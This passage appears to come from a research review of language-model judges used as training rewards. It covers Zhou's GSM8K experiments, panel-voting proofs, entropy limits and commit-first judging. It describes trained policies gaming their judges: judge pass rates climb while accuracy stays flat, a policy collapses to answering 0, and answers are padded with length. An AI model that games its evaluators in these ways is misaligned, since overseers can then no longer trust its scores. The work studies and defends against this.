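*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on language-model judges. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each training question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then judged them without seeing the correct answer. Training made the model more likely to produce the answers it had accepted and less likely to produce the ones it had rejected. A program checked the final answers to 1,319 test questions against the known solutions, but the judge did not see the results and training did not use them.

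Averaged over three runs, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy went from 21% to 20%. To see whether the training method itself was responsible, Zhou repeated the experiment using the known answers as the reward. Accuracy then rose by about 3 points, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy barely changed.

Judges that had played no part in the training also became more likely to accept the wrong answers. These are the false-positive rates in one of the three runs:

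| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The table shows the most conservative run. Across the three runs, the average rate at which all three model families accepted a wrong answer rose from 43.6% to 65.1%. These wrong answers contained arithmetic errors rather than formatting tricks, and they were shorter than before and neatly laid out.

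Every wrong answer that all three judges accepted has a verdict entropy of 0. Zhou did not measure entropy, and we cannot tell from the published rates whether the average rose or fell after training. Before training, Gemma accepted 76.4% of the wrong answers and all three judges accepted 43.8%, so the judges must have disagreed on at least 32.6%. They disagreed on at most 56.2%, because they unanimously accepted the rest. Average entropy on wrong answers was therefore between 0.30 and 0.52 bits. The same calculation gives 0.34 to 0.41 bits after training, which lies inside the earlier range.

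An evaluator might have noticed little from the entropy on individual questions. After training, the three families unanimously accepted answers to 255 questions where they had not done so before. On 117 of these, all three had rejected the earlier answer, so the entropy was 0 both times. On the other 138, the panel had been split, and the entropy fell from 0.918 bits to 0.

Requiring unanimity during training did not help either. When Zhou rewarded the policy only for answers that all three judge families accepted, the share of its wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, a held-out judge with no role in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%, so comparing the training judges with it would have given false reassurance.

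The set-up was chosen to leave a lot of room for errors. The policy had to answer in a short structured format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%. Write a for accuracy, t for the share of correct answers the judge accepts and f for the share of wrong answers it accepts. The pass rate is at + (1 − a)f, so it exceeds accuracy by

(1 − a)f − a(1 − t)

The gap can never be more than 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong. When Qwen3 models could reason step by step and were right 76–88% of the time, the gap was 9 to 13 points, compared with 74 in the main experiment. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the policy was 89% accurate and the judge slightly underestimated that accuracy.

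The models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the result varied between runs. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, three of five runs showed the inflation. Current frontier models would get few GSM8K questions wrong, so the finding matters most for tasks near the limit of a policy's ability. Zhou found a similar weakness in programming tasks where the policy was free to reason but solved only 30%. Even when the policy had not been trained on the verdicts, three judges unanimously accepted 16% of the wrong programs, about 2.4 times the share expected if their errors were independent.

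### Why a stricter vote leaves the weakness in place

An evaluator might respond by requiring a larger majority. Zhou proves a limit on what this can achieve for any *monotone* rule, meaning one where changing a judge's verdict from reject to accept never turns the panel's acceptance into a rejection. Majority voting and unanimity are both monotone.

The proof assumes that the judges all respond to one shared signal, s, which measures how plausible an answer looks. Judge i accepts a wrong answer with probability qᵢ(s), which never falls as s rises, and the judges vote independently once s is fixed. The argument then takes three steps:

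1. Give each judge a random number between 0 and 1, and let the judge accept if its number is no greater than qᵢ(s). This reproduces the right probabilities.
2. Raise s while keeping the random numbers the same. Some judges may switch from reject to accept, but none can switch the other way, so a monotone rule can only become more favourable to the answer.
3. The rule accepts whenever all the judges do, which has a probability equal to the product of the qᵢ(s). If the answer is plausible enough for every qᵢ(s) to approach 1, the product approaches 1 too.

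Adding an entropy condition doesn't avoid this result. For example, a panel of five might accept an output if the majority accepts it and the entropy is below 0.8 bits. Votes of five to zero and four to one in favour pass, and three to two fails. The rule therefore requires at least four acceptances, which is a supermajority, so the proposition covers it. Lowering the entropy limit to 0 makes the rule require unanimity.

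A stricter vote still catches more errors. If three independent judges each accept a wrong answer 90% of the time, a majority accepts it 97% of the time and all three accept it 73% of the time. The proposition is only that this protection disappears as the errors become more convincing, and it depends on the judges relying on the shared signal. A judge that runs the code or looks up the dose responds to something other than plausibility and may reject an answer that looks perfect.

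The proposition does not cover a rule that sends unanimous acceptances to review, because that rule is not monotone, but judges often accept good answers unanimously too. In the run shown in the table above, the three families unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training and about 64% of the correct ones, so the rule would have flagged a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones. About 77% of the flagged answers would still have been wrong, but only because four out of five answers overall were wrong.

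For numerical scores, Afrin and Shihab show the same blindness by splitting each judge's error into a shared part, c, and an individual part, u, that is independent of the others. For J judges,

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

The shared part does not appear in the second formula. If five judges have no shared error and an individual variance of 1, their disagreement is 0.8, and the error of their average has a variance of 0.2. If they instead have a shared variance of 1 and an individual variance of 0.1, their disagreement drops to 0.08, while the variance of the error rises about fivefold to 1.02.

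Averaging still helps because it removes much of the error particular to each judge. When Afrin and Shihab had reward models choose the best of 32 answers to each mathematics question, five models together overstated the quality of their choices less than single models did, and chose correct answers slightly more often. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, a policy trained on its average reward converges on what that average favours, including any bias the members share.

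A log of the whole training run does not fill this gap. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, compare two cases with the same fixed verifier, the program that accepts or rejects each answer. Every accepted answer is correct in the first case, while some are wrong in the second. The verifier returns the same verdicts in both, so training proceeds the same way and the two logs are statistically identical. Any alarm based on the log therefore goes off equally often whether or not the verifier has accepted wrong answers. The same argument applies to the individual votes of a fixed panel, and so to their entropy.

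Although this rules out a guarantee, an evaluator can still make a useful guess. The evaluator may know from past expert checks that a certain pattern of votes usually indicates a problem, but that knowledge came from outside the log. Moya and colleagues add such knowledge by checking some of the accepted answers during training and using the results to correct the policy. In their experiments, this reduced accepted errors and increased the number of correct answers.

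### Using disagreement during training

Some developers use disagreement between judges to decide which answers a policy should learn from. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base to answer medical questions, with two judges scoring each answer against a rubric. The reward was the average of the two scores. If the scores differed by more than 30% of the scale, the answer instead received the average reward of the other answers to the same question, so the policy learned nothing from it.

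Leaving out the disputed answers affected only about 5% of answers but made a noticeable difference. On HealthBench, graded by a third model, policies trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite or DeepSeek-V3.1 as the only judge scored 0.296 and 0.338 respectively. Averaging the two judges gave 0.307, worse than DeepSeek alone, but leaving out the disputed answers raised the score to 0.347. The benefit is much less certain on GPQA Diamond, a science test with an answer key, where the best ensemble got 41.2% of questions right and the best single judge got 40.6%.

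The filter removes answers that divide the judges but keeps those that mislead both. Long answers may be an example. Before training, 4% of the policy's answers reached a limit of 4,000 characters. That share rose to 16% after training with Gemini alone and to 76% with DeepSeek alone. Using another judge, GPT-4o-mini, Liu and colleagues found that penalising length kept answers short without lowering their scores, which means that much of the extra text was unnecessary.

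Training can also produce agreement without any improvement. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, a policy whose reward was averaged across four evaluators ended up writing wrong answers in formulaic templates that most of the evaluators endorsed. In a version where the policy evaluated itself, showing the evaluator the correct answers to just 1% of the training questions largely prevented the collapse.

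*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes the extreme case, a policy rewarded when its answer matched the majority of its own attempts. It learned to give 0 as the final answer to unrelated science problems. In one, it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then answered 0. All its attempts agreed, so their entropy was 0 and the reward was at its maximum.

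Agreement worked much better as a reward when the policy could not influence it. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, rewarded models for giving the answer that most of their samples gave before training, and for saying "I don't know" where those samples had disagreed. On new questions, this did almost as well as training with the answer key, probably because the earlier samples were fixed, so the policy could not increase its reward by making its attempts agree on something easier.

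The same study shows that judges can also share a mistaken doubt about correct answers. Yue and Vance had judges from several companies decide whether short factual answers were correct, and made the judges strict so that the policy would learn to admit uncertainty. The judges tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Republic. Only 12 such answers came up among the 750 training questions, and a majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of them. The two policies trained on that vote then refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known, including ones that never came up in training.

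No policy was gaming the judges in this case, and an evaluator who checked only accepted answers would not have found the cause. A random sample of outputs for review should therefore include some that the panel unanimously rejected.

### Judges that commit to an answer first

If judges are swayed by how plausible an answer looks, it can help to have them work out their own answer before assessing it. Zhou first told the judge to solve the problem itself while grading, and to reject the answer if unsure. After training, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the policy's wrong answers. In a *commit-first* version, the judge had to write down its own final answer before comparing the two, and the policy's answer passed only if they matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, although the judge could see the policy's answer in both versions.

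The improvement occurs because a judge that solves the problem independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems when allowed to reason, so its false-positive rate could be at most about 7%. The judge told to solve the problem while grading had a rate of 71.9%, which shows that it was not solving the problem independently.

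Zhou also used as the training reward a stricter version in which the judge never saw the policy's answer. Over three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Accuracy stayed roughly the same, so the method prevented the inflation but did not make the policy better at mathematics.

Verdict entropy would again be low, because a completely fooled panel nearly always accepts wrong answers unanimously and so has an entropy near 0. That is close to the 0.03 bits expected on wrong answers from three independent judges with a false-positive rate of 1.2%, who nearly always agree to reject them.

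The method is limited by the accuracy of the judge's own answers. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write Python functions over 12 rounds. The two best-scoring programs in each round were the starting point for the next. Half the score came from tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as judge. Gozel then used hidden tests to identify which high-scoring programs were faulty.

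| Task | Judging | Faulty programs with high scores, out of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | Ordinary | 90 and 93 in two runs |
| Merging intervals | Commit-first | 0 and 0 |
| Parsing durations | Ordinary | 37 and 41 |
| Parsing durations | Commit-first | 50 and 75 |

In the interval task, programs wrongly joined the ranges 1–2 and 3–4 into a single range, and the ordinary judge cited the faulty line as a reason for full marks. The judge avoided this mistake when it committed to its own solution first. In the duration task, the judge's own solution accepted badly formed input, so programs with the same fault matched it and scored well.

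Having the judges solve the tasks themselves is an inexpensive way to help predict which of these will happen. Gozel asked the judges to solve each task three times and ran the hidden tests on their solutions. Neither Opus nor the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 ever solved the duration task, so a panel of the two could have unanimously endorsed faulty solutions. Opus solved the interval task only once in three attempts, which suggests that its perfect record in judging that task was partly luck. Haiku solved it every time, and even with ordinary judging it gave high scores to only 4 faulty programs, so a larger model is not always the safer judge.

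Few evaluators seem to use the method by default. Gozel found it in none of 24 ready-made judge configurations from eight popular evaluation tools. Nine of the configurations told the judge to work through the problem with the answer already in view, the approach that had failed in Zhou's experiment.

Committing first also requires an answer that a reply can be matched against. A judge can write down a drug dose before reading a reply about dosage, but a letter of condolence has no single correct version. Even programs are hard to match, because two correct ones may look quite different. Zhou leaves open-ended work to future research and suggests that judges might commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead.

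*Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (2026) tested a similar method for comparing two answers. A judge first listed the strengths and errors of both answers without choosing between them. It then had to pick a winner from that list without seeing the original answers, and its evaluations got worse.
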